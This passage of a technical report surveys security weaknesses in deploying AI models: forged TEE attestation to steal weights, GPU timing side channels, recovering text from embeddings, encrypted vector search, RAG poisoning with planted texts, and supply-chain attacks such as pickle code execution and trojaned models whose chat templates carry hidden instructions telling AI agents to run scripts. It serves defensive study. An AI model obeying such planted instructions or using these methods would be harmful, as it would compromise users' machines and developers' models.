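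The attack works without physical access to the machine that normally runs the model. In the key-release example, a thief could buy a suitable server, extract its certification key at home and forge a report that contains the approved measurement 3fa9, the broker's nonce and a hash of the thief's public key. With a report from a rented GPU attached, the forged report passes every check, and the broker seals the data key to the thief's public key.

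The thief also needs the encrypted weights, but the scheme treats that file as safe to hand out, and the ministry already has a copy. The developer loses the model even if the ministry and all other customers have done nothing wrong. Someone can also obtain users' prompts by diverting their traffic to a machine with a forged report. The users' software will accept the report and send the prompts because the signature is valid.

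Chuang and colleagues demonstrated a similar effect on Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential contracts with tokens worth about $57 million in total. The computers that validate its transactions all keep the same master key inside SGX enclaves. Without targeting the attestation keys, the researchers extracted a private key from one machine's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the confidential data of the whole network.

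### Whether physical attacks should count

Intel and AMD do not regard these physical attacks as defects they need to fix. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

In its H100 white paper, NVIDIA excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks but promises protection against basic ones, including interposers on PCIe and DDR memory. It lists as a goal that such interposers "cannot leak data or code". NVIDIA can keep this promise for PCIe, where it designed the encryption. But the DDR memory belongs to the processor, and NVIDIA leaves its protection to the processor vendors, who exclude interposers from their threat models. A customer who read only NVIDIA's paper could reasonably think that TEE.fail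 was impossible.

The security expert Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, entirely rejects the exclusion of physical attacks. He accepts that the attacks require physical access but says "that's exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The strength of his objection depends on who owns the building where the hardware is kept.

Excluding physical attacks is fairly reasonable when the cloud company is trusted. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that a stranger can't walk into one of Google's data centres and start attaching boards to memory modules. It also notes that the attack takes about 15 minutes once someone is inside, so a bribed technician could carry it out. The TEE still makes attacks harder for a remote intruder or another customer on the same machine, and ANSSI,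 the French cybersecurity agency, recommends CVMs as an extra layer for this purpose in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025). The paper also found that no cloud offering lets the customer check a CVM's whole start-up sequence, partly because the provider supplies the first code that runs, so a cloud customer has to trust the provider in any case.

When the host is hostile, the exclusion leaves out the main attacker. TEE.fail requires control of the building and the operating system, and the ministry has both. Four weeks before TEE.fail was published, ANSSI had concluded that confidential computing is "not secure enough to protect data integrity and confidentiality against a hostile administrator" who mounts targeted, active attacks. It advises choosing a provider one trusts or using one's own hardware in a controlled place. A developer whose customer insists on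 running the model on its own premises can do neither. On the processors that Chuang and colleagues tested, the key-release scheme would stop a careless or lightly motivated ministry, but a determined one could defeat it for less than the price of a laptop.

A state could also recruit the technician at the trusted cloud company or pressure a supplier. ANSSI counts anyone, including a state, who can copy the keys that a manufacturer puts into its chips as a separate class of attacker, and notes that vendors exclude this class too. RAND's condition that a TEE must withstand physical attack already ruled out Hopper GPUs, and now also rules out the processors that Chuang and colleagues tested.

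### Attacks from the host's software

ANSSI's warning also rests on software attacks. The host still delivers interrupts to a CVM. These signals normally tell an operating system that a disk has finished reading or that a program needs attention. The operating system pauses its current work, runs a short routine to handle the interrupt and then resumes. Nobody designed these routines to handle false interrupts from the host. In the Heckler and WeSee attacks, a malicious hypervisor sends the CVM unexpected interrupts, and the routine changes the course of a program that was running correctly. If this happens while the program is checking a password, the check may pass when it should have failed.

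An administrator who logs in to the CVM this way can read the decrypted weights from its memory, which could be as bad for the weights as a stolen key. The launch measurement does not reveal the intrusion. ANSSI advises CVM owners to treat everything from the host as untrusted, including interrupts and the behaviour of virtual devices. It adds that this takes expert knowledge and that the default images may lack the necessary protections.

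The host can also interrupt a CVM after every instruction and observe each step, which helps it work out secrets from the path a program takes. Manufacturers have added defences against this single-stepping, but ANSSI cites TDXdown, an attack on Intel's TDX, as an example of attackers obtaining information through the defence itself. Manufacturers do not claim to prevent leaks through shared caches or the pattern of memory pages a program uses.

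According to Unmitigated Risk, HyperTheft (2024) extracts a model's weights through ciphertext side channels, the repetitions that deterministic encryption leaves visible. The stored weights don't change while a model runs, so repetitions in them reveal very little. The useful information has to come from intermediate results, which depend on the weights and which the program repeatedly writes to the same addresses. The TEE is switched on during such an attack, because the attacker reads its ciphertext. The danger is greatest for models that run on the CPU, because a large model on a GPU does most of its calculations in memory that the host cannot read, even as ciphertext.

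*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* also undermines the distinction between physical and software attacks. It describes an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that uses only software, so AMD cannot dismiss it for requiring physical tampering. The attacker first runs unauthorised code on the small security processor inside the chip, then reads out the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation key. AMD derives a different key for each firmware version so that a verifier can tell an updated machine from an outdated one. An attacker who has the seed can compute the key for the newest version and sign a report that appears to come from an updated machine.

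### What another tenant can learn from timing

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 concern customers who share a server without controlling it. Neither recovered weights.

*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes a timing attack on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a processor with a Hopper GPU that can use the processor's memory directly. When a program on the GPU has accessed a piece of that memory 256 times, the hardware asks the driver to move it to the GPU. The GH200 can be divided into partitions for different customers, but all partitions share the driver and the 256 counters that trigger these moves. An attacker can therefore measure how long its own memory moves take and infer what another partition is doing.

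In this way, Nazaraliyev and colleagues told different language models apart with around 90 per cent accuracy or better, and estimated how many tokens a model had processed with an average error of 4.6 tokens. NVIDIA replied that it does not consider this a security issue because the leak is coarse and untrusted customers do not share NVLink. The researchers answered that their attack does not need a shared NVLink.

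*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which the attacker and the victim each had a whole GPU, but both GPUs used the same memory controller in the host. When the victim's GPU sends data to many different pages of host memory, the attacker's reads become slightly slower. From the length of each slow period, the attacker could rank answers by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). With some models, the attacker could also tell whether the model had refused a request. The best balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies for refusals and for other answers, was 0.955, where guessing would give 0.5.

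The attack works only if the victim's model keeps sending data to the processor's memory, as a model too large for its GPU might. A production set-up whose transfers came in bursts did not leak measurably. Even in favourable conditions, the attack failed on about a third of the fresh victim processes. Placing the two customers on different memory controllers almost eliminated the signal.

Neither study tested confidential mode. In *PAGE404*, the customers were containers that shared one driver, whereas a confidential GPU takes its commands from a driver inside the CVM. Song and colleagues demonstrated their channel between ordinary processes, containers and user accounts. Separate CVMs would remove the shared driver, but probably not the competition for the memory controller, because encrypted data also occupies it. Confidential mode also disables the GPU's performance counters, which are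 often used for spying, but Song and colleagues did not use them.

Both studies also built covert channels, in which a program on the victim's side deliberately sends data to the attacker. The channel on the GH200 carried about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5 per cent error rate. Sending a one-terabyte model at that rate would take some 30 years, but a 256-bit key would take 0.03 seconds. The channel between separate GPUs carried only 20 bits per second, so the key would take about 13 seconds. Neither channel would trigger limits on outgoing network traffic, since nothing crosses the network. An intruder who has taken over the serving program could use such a channel to pass the key to an accomplice on the same server.

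### What defenders can do now

After TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began to check where a machine is as well as what it runs. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way to assure users that a CVM runs in a data centre. A stricter method is to list the individual processors that may receive secrets. Each chip has its own certificate, so a key extracted from a server in someone's garage cannot be used to impersonate a chip on the list. This would stop the thief in the earlier example. It would not stop someone with physical access to a listed chip from attacking it, and users would again have to trust whoever guards the building. A location check on the ministry's server would correctly show that the machine is in the ministry.

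Patches work against many of the software attacks. ANSSI advises providers to install firmware fixes as soon as they appear, and users to check the firmware version in the attestation report. These steps don't stop TEE.fail, which worked on a fully updated machine, and Intel has indicated that no update can change the encryption in existing processors. A leaked AMD seed also makes the reported version number worthless as evidence.

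Once someone discovers that a chip's key has leaked, the manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificate, and verifiers should then reject its reports. A thief who forges one report, collects the data key and never uses the certification key again leaves little evidence of the leak. Revocation also cannot recover weights that have already been stolen.

Hiding the ciphertext, as AMD's Zen 5 does, still helps against a remote intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, even though an interposer bypasses it.

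Non-deterministic encryption would address the cause of these attacks. It adds little overhead on the link to the GPU, where a running count of messages is enough. Memory is harder, because a program may rewrite any block at any time, so every block needs its own counter. If each 64-byte block had an 8-byte counter, a terabyte would need another 125 gigabytes for the counters. The processor would also have to fetch the right counter for each access and check that an attacker had not replaced it with an old one. Earlier SGX processors for personal computers had stronger encryption but supported only 512 megabytes of protected memory. Intel gave up the stronger encryption in the server versions to reach a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues say that combining stronger encryption with that much memory needs further research, and they expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable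 future.

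## Encrypted storage and search of embeddings

A server that runs a model often searches a vector store, which may belong to another company. The hospital from the first section could send that company only the embeddings of its notes and keep the text. The store would return the ID of the nearest note, and the hospital would look up the text. This protects patients only if nobody can turn an embedding back into a note, and since 2023 researchers have found several ways to do that.

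### Recovering text from an embedding

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced Vec2Text, which guesses the text and then improves the guess:

1. A language model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings makes a first guess from the stolen embedding.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the embedding model that the victim used.
3. A second language model compares the two embeddings and writes a better guess.
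4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, up to 50 times in the main tests.

The attacker only needs to send text to the embedding model, which anyone can do with a commercial one. At 2023 prices, embedding five million texts of 70 tokens each to make training pairs cost $35.

*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tests the same attack on newer commercial models. The table gives the share of texts each attack recovered exactly.

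| Source | Embedding model and texts | Length | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 tokens | 92% |
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base, clinical notes | 32 tokens | 26% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI's ada-002, web passages | About 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| Morris and colleagues | OpenAI's ada-002, web passages | About 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, health questions | 60–80 characters | 47.4% |
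| Elaasar and Lopes | OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, general instructions | 60–80 characters | 24.5% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | Mistral's mistral-embed, health questions | 60–80 characters | 31.6% |

Exact recovery becomes much rarer as texts get longer, but an inexact reconstruction can still reveal a lot. Vec2Text recovered 89 per cent of the full names in the clinical notes, where invented names had replaced the patients' real ones.

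The rates from 2026 are lower at least partly because Elaasar and Lopes ran a weaker attack, with at most five corrections and only one candidate text at a time. They recovered 14.8 per cent of the health questions from GTR-base, the model that gave the 92 per cent rate in 2023. In the 2023 tests, following one candidate instead of several cut the rate from 92 to about 41 per cent. An attacker who used more corrections and candidates could therefore probably recover more than 47.4 per cent. However, the health questions often shared phrasing, which may have made them easier to recover, and they were not patients' records.

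Later attacks need less preparation. *ALGEN* (2025) reports that its attack works from a few leaked samples, whereas earlier methods used 100,000 to 5 million. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes a method that does not need a new attack model for each embedding model, though it recovers the main meaning rather than the exact wording.

An attacker may not need to know which embedding model the victim used. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator, vec2vec, that converts embeddings from an unknown model into those of a known one, without using any text embedded by both. Training rewards translated vectors that are statistically similar to real ones, keep their distances from one another, and return to the original when translated back. The researchers then ran an existing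 text-recovery method on the translated embeddings and used GPT-4o to judge whether the recovered text revealed any information about the original. It did for up to 80 per cent of 50 company emails and 67 per cent of tweets, depending on the pair of models. This is a much looser standard than exact recovery. For example, from an email that began "The following expense report is ready for approval", the attack produced "The upcoming expense statement from YYYY MM Dec". The attack also needs many stolen embeddings. In one test, 50,000 worked almost as well as a million, but 10,000 gave very poor translations.

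One defence is to add random noise to the embeddings. Kurilenko notes in *SHARD* (2026) that *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025), a reproduction of the Vec2Text study, found the attack sensitive to noise. But when Kurilenko added enough noise for a strict mathematical privacy guarantee, the quality of the search ranking fell to at most 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the noise was low enough to keep the ranking good, an attacker could still match at least 99.5 per cent of the noisy embeddings to their originals. Attackers can also adapt to noise. In *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026), a trained program removes the noise before another recovers the text.

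### Why ordinary encryption gets in the way

A search ranks the stored embeddings by their distance from the query. Many embedding models produce vectors of length one, and for two such vectors

‖*x* − *y*‖² = 2 − 2(*x*·*y*),

where the dot product *x*·*y* multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The nearest entry is thus the one with the highest dot product.

Ordinary encryption hides how similar two embeddings are. Two nearly identical notes have nearly identical embeddings, but once encrypted with AES, the standard symmetric method, those embeddings look no more alike than any other two. *Privacy-Preserving Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search on High-Dimensional Data* (2025) calls such methods "distance incomparable". The user therefore has to download encrypted candidates, decrypt them and compute the distances on their own device. Downloading all the embeddings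 for 8.8 million passages, with 768 four-byte numbers each, would require transferring 27 gigabytes.

Most vector stores therefore encrypt embeddings only at rest. This doesn't reduce search accuracy, but the server has to decrypt the embeddings into memory, where they and the queries are as exposed as a model's weights on an ordinary server. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (April 2026) found no deployed system that searched embeddings without decrypting them.

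Encryption at rest also helps with deletion. Many databases only mark an entry as deleted and leave its embedding in the index. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) shows that Vec2Text can still recover part of the text from these embeddings. When the database encrypted the entries with AES and then destroyed the key, nothing was recoverable.

### A secret rotation

One tempting compromise is to multiply every embedding by a secret matrix *Q* that rotates it. A rotation changes all the numbers but preserves lengths and angles, so

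(*Qx*)·(*Qy*) = *x*·*y*.

The two-number embeddings *x* = (0.6, 0.8) and *y* = (0.8, 0.6) have a dot product of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A quarter turn *Q* changes (*a*, *b*) to (−*b*, *a*), so the server stores *Qx* = (−0.8, 0.6) and *Qy* = (−0.6, 0.8), whose dot product is also 0.96. If the owner rotates each query the same way, the server returns exactly the right entries without seeing an original embedding.

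Now suppose an attacker knows both original embeddings and their rotated versions. If the top row of *Q* is (*p*, *q*), the two pairs give

0.6*p* + 0.8*q* = −0.8 and 0.8*p* + 0.6*q* = −0.6,

so *p* = 0 and *q* = −1. The bottom row follows in the same way and is (1, 0). With *n* dimensions, the attacker needs *n* pairs whose original embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. Writing the originals as the columns of a matrix *X* and the rotated versions as the columns of *Y*, the attacker computes

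*Q* = *YX*⁻¹

and can then undo the rotation for the whole store. For a typical embedding, 768 pairs are enough.

Such pairs are easy to get. The hospital's store may include published drug leaflets, which anyone can run through the same embedding model, and a curious employee can do the same with their own notes. The attacker also has to know which rotated vector belongs to which text, but because the rotation preserves distances, they can often work this out from the distances among the known texts. *Breaching Euclidean Distance-Preserving Data Perturbation Using Few Known Inputs* (Giannella, Liu and Kargupta, 2009) describes an attack that does this. With four known records in a 16-dimensional dataset, it could estimate an unknown record to within 7 per cent with a probability above 0.8.

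Kurilenko tested the attack on text embeddings that had been compressed to half their dimensions and rotated. The attacker could work out the rotation from about as many known pairs as there were remaining dimensions. The attacker then identified the source paragraph 99.8 per cent of the time, using a reference collection that overlapped with the store. Kurilenko's alternative gives each region of the store its own rotation, so the attacker has to collect pairs for each one. In a test with Vec2Text, a score for shared words fell from 0.665 to 0.242 when the rotation was unknown. Eight known pairs were enough to recover much of that loss when the scheme left a large part of each embedding unrotated for a first rough search. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) likewise concludes that keeping a rotation secret does not stop others from learning it.

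The rotation can also leak without any human mistake. In *Ghost Vectors*, an attacker with access to the server's configuration reads the matrix from it and reverses the rotation.

### Encryption that roughly preserves distances

A scheme called SAP adds noise to make such an attack less exact. The owner multiplies each embedding by a secret factor *s* and adds a small random vector:

*c* = *sx* + noise.

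The setting β controls the amount of noise. The server can still compare the results directly, so the search runs at normal speed, but entries at similar distances may change places in the ranking.

*A Unified Benchmark for Privacy-preserving Vector Search* (Kermarrec, Randl and colleagues, 2026) compared SAP with three stronger schemes on one machine, using passages from MS MARCO, a standard collection of web texts. It measured recall, the share of the ten true nearest entries that are among the ten returned. Without noise (β = 0), SAP's recall was 0.93, the same as for unprotected search. It fell to 0.82 at β = 0.5 and 0.70 at β = 1.

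The paper reports that SAP matches unprotected search, but its speed tests used β = 0, a setting that adds no noise and that the paper describes as insecure. Adding noise does not slow the search, so the speed claim still holds. However, an owner who wants any of SAP's protection has to accept lower recall.

Even with noise, the server's operator can tell roughly which entries lie close together. If the operator guesses the embedding model, they can compare groups of entries with embeddings of public texts and label the groups by topic. Each query also gets fresh noise, so an operator who sees many queries about the same subject can average the noise out.

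CAPRISE, a variant described in *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026), hides the distances among stored entries and preserves only those between a query and the entries. It still reveals to the server which entries lie near each query. According to *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, CAPRISE also disturbs the ranking so much that reliably finding the true top ten requires fetching 108 to 571 candidates.

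### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it cannot read. Write *E*(*a*) for the encryption of *a*. The server can add *E*(*a*) and *E*(*b*) to get *E*(*a* + *b*), and it can multiply *E*(*a*) by a number it knows. If the query is (0.6, 0.8) and a stored entry is (0.8, 0.6), the server computes

0.8 × *E*(0.6) + 0.6 × *E*(0.8) = *E*(0.96)

and returns the result, which only the user can decrypt.

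In this example, the server knew the stored entry. *GoldenRetriever* (2026) works the same way, so it protects the query but not the stored entries. *Hybrid privacy-aware semantic search* (2026) also encrypts the query. Its searches over a million documents took about 0.29 seconds each, measured on one machine and excluding network time, with almost no loss in ranking quality.

Encrypting the store as well takes a lot of space. In *Billion-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search under Fully Homomorphic Encryption on a Single GPU* (2026), an encrypted vector of 128 numbers takes up about 51 kilobytes, about 100 times its unencrypted size at four bytes per number. A billion such vectors would take up about 51 terabytes. To avoid this, the prototype kept the database unencrypted on the server and encrypted the entries needed for each query. It therefore shows how fast the calculation runs but does not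 hide the store from the server.

Speed depends heavily on the implementation. *Encrypted Federated Search Using Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) reports that an encrypted search over three databases of about 100 records each took 20.5 seconds, compared with 0.174 seconds without encryption.

Two of the schemes in Kermarrec and colleagues' benchmark, EMVP and BNTM, encrypt both the query and the store with more specialised methods. At a recall of 0.9 on all 8.8 million passages, unprotected search answered 49 queries per second, EMVP 12 and BNTM 1.1. BNTM was thus 11 times slower than EMVP. (Kermarrec and colleagues give a factor of 44.6, which is actually the comparison with unprotected search.)

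However, EMVP sends back 126 megabytes per query at this size, while BNTM sends 1.6. The benchmark ran on a single machine and did not include transfer time. At 100 megabits per second, EMVP's reply alone would take ten seconds to transfer. Below about one gigabit per second, BNTM would probably be faster overall. BNTM also lets the user check that the server calculated correctly, which made each query take about 1.4 times as long in a test on 100,000 passages. Kermarrec and colleagues could not certify BNTM's exact level of security, because its inventors had not published all the necessary parameters.

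### What the server learns from access patterns

Searching millions of entries one by one is slow, so stores usually sort them into clusters and search only the few nearest to the query. With EMVP and BNTM, the server cannot read the query or the entries, but it can see which clusters it searches for each query. Encryption can make the same query look different each time, but the server will still search the same clusters.

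Suppose the company that runs the hospital's store sees a query to cluster 212 every time a certain consultant is on duty. If it knows the consultant is an oncologist, it can guess the subject of that cluster. It can then infer something about a patient in the maternity ward when a query to cluster 212 comes from there. The longer the company keeps its records, the more such links it can make.

An attacker who can add entries may learn more. *How Query Distribution Knowledge Breaks Multidimensional Encrypted Range Queries, With Guarantees* (2025) describes attacks on databases that answer range queries, such as all patients between 40 and 50 with a certain blood pressure. The leaked access patterns let an attacker reconstruct the arrangement of the encrypted records, but not its position, scale or rotation. One earlier attack determined these by planting records with known values. The method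 does not carry over directly to nearest-neighbour search, which is a different operation, but planted entries could provide known points there too.

Tiptoe, the fourth scheme in the benchmark, hides the choice of cluster from the server. The user sends an encrypted vector that covers all the clusters, with the query in one place and zeros everywhere else, and the server must process the entire store. This took about half a second per query on 100,000 passages, and Kermarrec and colleagues estimate 46 seconds for 8.8 million. Recall was at most 0.28, partly because Tiptoe searches only one cluster, but the researchers had switched off two features that normally improve recall so that all schemes would use the same clusters.

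### Compass

Zhu, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Compass*, take a different approach, in which the server only stores encrypted data and the user's computer does the searching. Compass relies on oblivious RAM, a way of reading remote data without revealing which item one wants. The server arranges the encrypted entries in a binary tree. Each place in the tree, or bucket, holds a few entries or meaningless filler. To read an entry, the user's computer:

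1. looks up, in a table of its own, which path from the top of the tree to the bottom contains the entry;
2. downloads and decrypts all the buckets on that path;
3. assigns the entry to a new, randomly chosen path;
4. encrypts the buckets afresh and writes them back, placing the entries as far down the path as their assignments allow.

With 1,024 paths, each read fetches 11 buckets. If the user reads the same entry again, the server sees another random path and cannot tell that it was the same entry.

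Compass uses this to search a graph that links each embedding to its neighbours, moving closer to the query at each step. Fetching every neighbour separately would take thousands of exchanges with the server. The user's computer therefore keeps a small, compressed hint about the embeddings, fetches only neighbours that lie towards the query, and requests several likely next steps at once. This reduces the average number of exchanges to between 8 and 16.

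Zhu and colleagues report that their encrypted search is as accurate as a leading unencrypted one. For collections the size of one user's data, a search took 0.05 to 0.09 seconds when the user and server were in the same region and 0.77 to 1.03 seconds across regions. Searching MS MARCO took 13 seconds over a slow connection between regions. Their system still reveals to the server the timing of each request, the rough size of the collection, and whether the user is searching, adding or deleting. Every bucket has a hash, so the user can detect if the server alters the data.

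Compass assumes that each collection belongs to one user. A hospital could put its own shared machine between its doctors and the store, but it would then have to protect that machine, which would hold the keys and the table of paths.

*MESS* (Cui and Dinh, 2026) is designed to hide access patterns without oblivious RAM. It turns each embedding into a string of bits, flips some of the bits at random, and lets the server search the resulting strings directly. Cui and Dinh claim that this also hides repeated searches. Unlike Compass, *MESS* relies on noise for protection. The noise also disturbs the ranking, so *MESS* searches several graphs to compensate.

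### A vector store inside a TEE

A TEE avoids these calculations because the server can search unencrypted embeddings in protected memory. The search gives the same results as an ordinary one and can use any index. The slowdown appears small, judging by Chrapek and colleagues' document search inside TDX, but Kermarrec and colleagues know of no published TEE-based vector store with measurements comparable to theirs.

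The owner has to trust the chip, and the attacks described in the previous section apply here too. The leak through memory pages matters especially for vector search, because the pages a search reads depend on the query. The host may therefore be able to tell which clusters a query searches, much as it can with EMVP. Running oblivious RAM inside the TEE could prevent this, but it would make the search slower.

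The table compares the methods. Times for at-rest encryption, SAP, EMVP, BNTM and Tiptoe are medians from the benchmark on 100,000 passages and exclude network delays. SAP's recall figures come from the full collection.

| Method | What the server sees | Accuracy lost | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption at rest | Everything, while it searches | None | 2.8 ms, as for unprotected search |
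| Secret rotation | All distances, and the embeddings once it has enough pairs | None | About the same |
| SAP | Approximate distances | Recall falls from 0.93 to 0.82 at β = 0.5 | 2.6 ms |
| EMVP | Which clusters a query touches | None from the encryption | 10 ms |
| BNTM | Which clusters a query touches | None from the encryption | 44 ms |
| Tiptoe | Timing and size of the traffic | Recall at most 0.28 as tested | 528 ms |
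| Compass | Type and timing of requests, rough size of the collection | None reported | 0.05 to 13 s, with the network |
| TEE | Timing, and possibly which memory pages the search uses | None | 6–7% more in one test |

For a single owner who does not trust the server at all, Compass offers the best combination of secrecy and accuracy. A hospital that trusts its provider's physical security but worries about hackers would do better with a TEE, which is faster and easier to share among many users.

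### Planted entries

A vector store also needs protection from tampering. Many AI systems answer a question by embedding it, fetching the nearest entries from the store and adding their text to the model's prompt. Anyone who can add an entry to the store can therefore influence the answers, even without access to the model.

Zou, Geng and colleagues gave the first large demonstration in *PoisonedRAG* (2024). They planted five texts for each target question in collections of millions of texts and got the model to give their chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. Each planted text had two parts. One made its embedding resemble that of the question, in the simplest version by repeating the question, and the other led the model to the wrong answer. In the hospital's collection of guidelines, such a text might begin "What is the maximum dose of this drug for a child?" and continue with a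 dose ten times too high.

*Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* describes a newer attack, Black-Hole, that uses the arrangement of the stored vectors. The attacker reads these vectors through the database's normal interface. A secret rotation or similar transformation does not prevent the attack, because it preserves the arrangement and the attacker can work directly with the transformed vectors.

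Signatures can keep an intruder who breaks into the store from adding or rewriting entries unnoticed. The hospital gives each authorised writer a signing key, and its software passes a retrieved text to the model only if the signature is valid. The signature has to cover the text and its embedding together. Otherwise, an intruder could attach the embedding of a common question to an old, properly signed guideline, which would turn up in response to the wrong question.

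Signing each entry separately does not reveal that an entry is missing or has been replaced with an outdated version that was once valid. To detect this, the hospital could also sign a hash of the whole collection with a version number. Even then, a dishonest server could return genuine entries that are not the nearest ones. BNTM's check and the hashes in Compass address this problem by letting the user verify the search itself.

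These checks do not stop an authorised writer from adding a harmful document. A contractor may have a grudge, or a well-meaning employee may import a web page poisoned by somebody else. The signature is still valid, the embedding matches the text, and the search is correct. The poisoned texts in *PoisonedRAG*, for example, need no false embeddings. The signature does show who added the document, so once the hospital discovers the problem, it can find and remove that writer's other entries. To catch the document earlier, somebody has to read it or scan it for suspicious content. Encryption makes this harder because the server cannot read the entries, so the hospital has to check each document before encrypting it.

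## How a model is altered or replaced between its maker and its user

Besides poisoning the documents a system reads, an attacker can alter the model itself, or swap it for another, after its maker has finished training it. The maker of the free model used by the bank in the first section, for example, saved the weights in a file and uploaded it to a model hub, a public site for sharing models. The bank finds the model there by name, downloads it along with other people's software, perhaps compiles it for its own chips, and loads it into a GPU. Researchers have shown how to interfere at each of these steps. The real attacks described below are cruder, and the criminals behind them mostly wanted users' passwords.

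### Files that run code when someone opens them

Many models circulate in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe a pickle file as a program for a small virtual machine inside Python, which rebuilds the saved object one instruction at a time. Some instructions import any Python function by name, and others call it. Honest models need both, for example to call the function that turns stored bytes into an array of weights. A malicious file could use them like this:

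1. Import os.system, the function that passes a command to the operating system.
2. Supply the text of a command, such as one that sends the user's saved passwords to a server.
3. Call the function with that text.
4. Rebuild the model as usual.

The command runs at step 3, before anyone has asked the model a question, and the model works normally afterwards.

Hugging Face, the largest model hub, introduced the safetensors format in 2022 to avoid this. A safetensors file starts with a header that lists the name, number format, shape and position of each block of weights, and can hold some descriptive text. The rest of the file is numbers. Loading it only copies them into memory, so an attacker has no instructions to misuse.

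But safetensors cannot show who produced the numbers or whether somebody has changed them. The numbers are also only part of a model. The architecture, the rules for splitting text into tokens and the chat template (which wraps each user's message in the text the model expects) usually come in separate files, and some models come with their own Python code, which the user must agree to run.

### How common pickle still is, and how well the defences work

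Kellas and colleagues counted the file formats in all Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9 per cent of these 16,661 repositories contained a pickle file. They report that 21 per cent contained only pickle, but their count of 4,553 pickle-only repositories works out to 27 per cent. Pickle-only repositories had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most popular models. Makers who switch to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, where older software can still load it. These figures are more than a year and a half old, but downloads of pickle models were still rising at the time.

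PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, now loads pickle files by default with a reader that allows only a short list of functions. This is a sound defence where it works, but 15.4 per cent of the 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined contained a model that the reader would reject. Some software therefore switches the reader off. The language library flair does so to load its own models, one of which had more than a million downloads.

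Scanners instead search a file for functions known to be dangerous. The researchers built two malicious models that got past two leading scanners, one by calling functions missing from the scanners' lists and the other by calling a forbidden function indirectly. Scanners also raise false alarms. Hugging Face's scanner marked the flair model as suspicious, and the researchers had to read the library's source code to establish that it was harmless.

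Their own tool, PickleBall, analyses the library that produced a model, works out which functions a harmless model from that library needs, and blocks all others. In their test, it stopped all 84 malicious models and added about 2.6 per cent to loading time. But it blocked a fifth of the 252 harmless models, so users have the same reason to switch it off.

### What attackers have uploaded

In November 2026 the security researcher Düzgün scanned 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, downloaded 2,428 times in total, according to *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). None of the attacks relied on pickle, and the best-documented ones used GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers. Programs that load a GGUF file stop reading at the end of the weights, so the attackers could attach a Windows trojan after that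 point without affecting the model.

The attackers hid a trojan in the model file, then changed the chat template so that the model began every answer with a command for the user to run. The command extracted the trojan and started it. Chatting with the model was not enough to infect a user. Three of the five repositories contained no trojan, but their templates included hidden instructions for AI agents with command-line access to download and run a script.

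HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* dates the two trojan-carrying models to 14 and 16 November and says they contained the trojan from the start, with the new template following on 26 November. 黃's less specific account, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, calls the early files clean. Either way, anybody who tested the models before 26 November would have seen normal answers. A hash recorded before then would have shown that the files later changed, but an honest update would also have changed the hash.

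黃 also passes on a warning from the company Spectrum Security that the template trick works with safetensors models, because their template comes from a separate settings file.

### Lookalike and reused names

Instead of altering a model, an attacker can trick users into downloading a different one. In May 2026 a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of OpenAI's openai/privacy-filter almost word for word and told users to run a script to start the model. On Windows the script installed a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours and six related repositories, most of them named after well-known models. The number of victims is unknown. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that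 HiddenLayer, the security company that found the repository, considered the download count almost certainly inflated.

The script looked up its next instructions on a public note-sharing site. The attackers could therefore replace the malware at any time without changing the repository or its hash.

If a maker deletes its account and the hub lets somebody else register the name, every program that still downloads "maker/model" gets the new owner's files, even though the name is correct. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrated this in 2025 against model catalogues run by Google and Microsoft.

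### Editing a single fact

The criminals in these cases attached malware to models but did not change the weights. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated a subtler attack, called PoisonGPT. The company edited the weights of an open model from the research group EleutherAI so that it said Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon, but otherwise behaved normally. It then uploaded the edited model under the name "EleuterAI", without the h.

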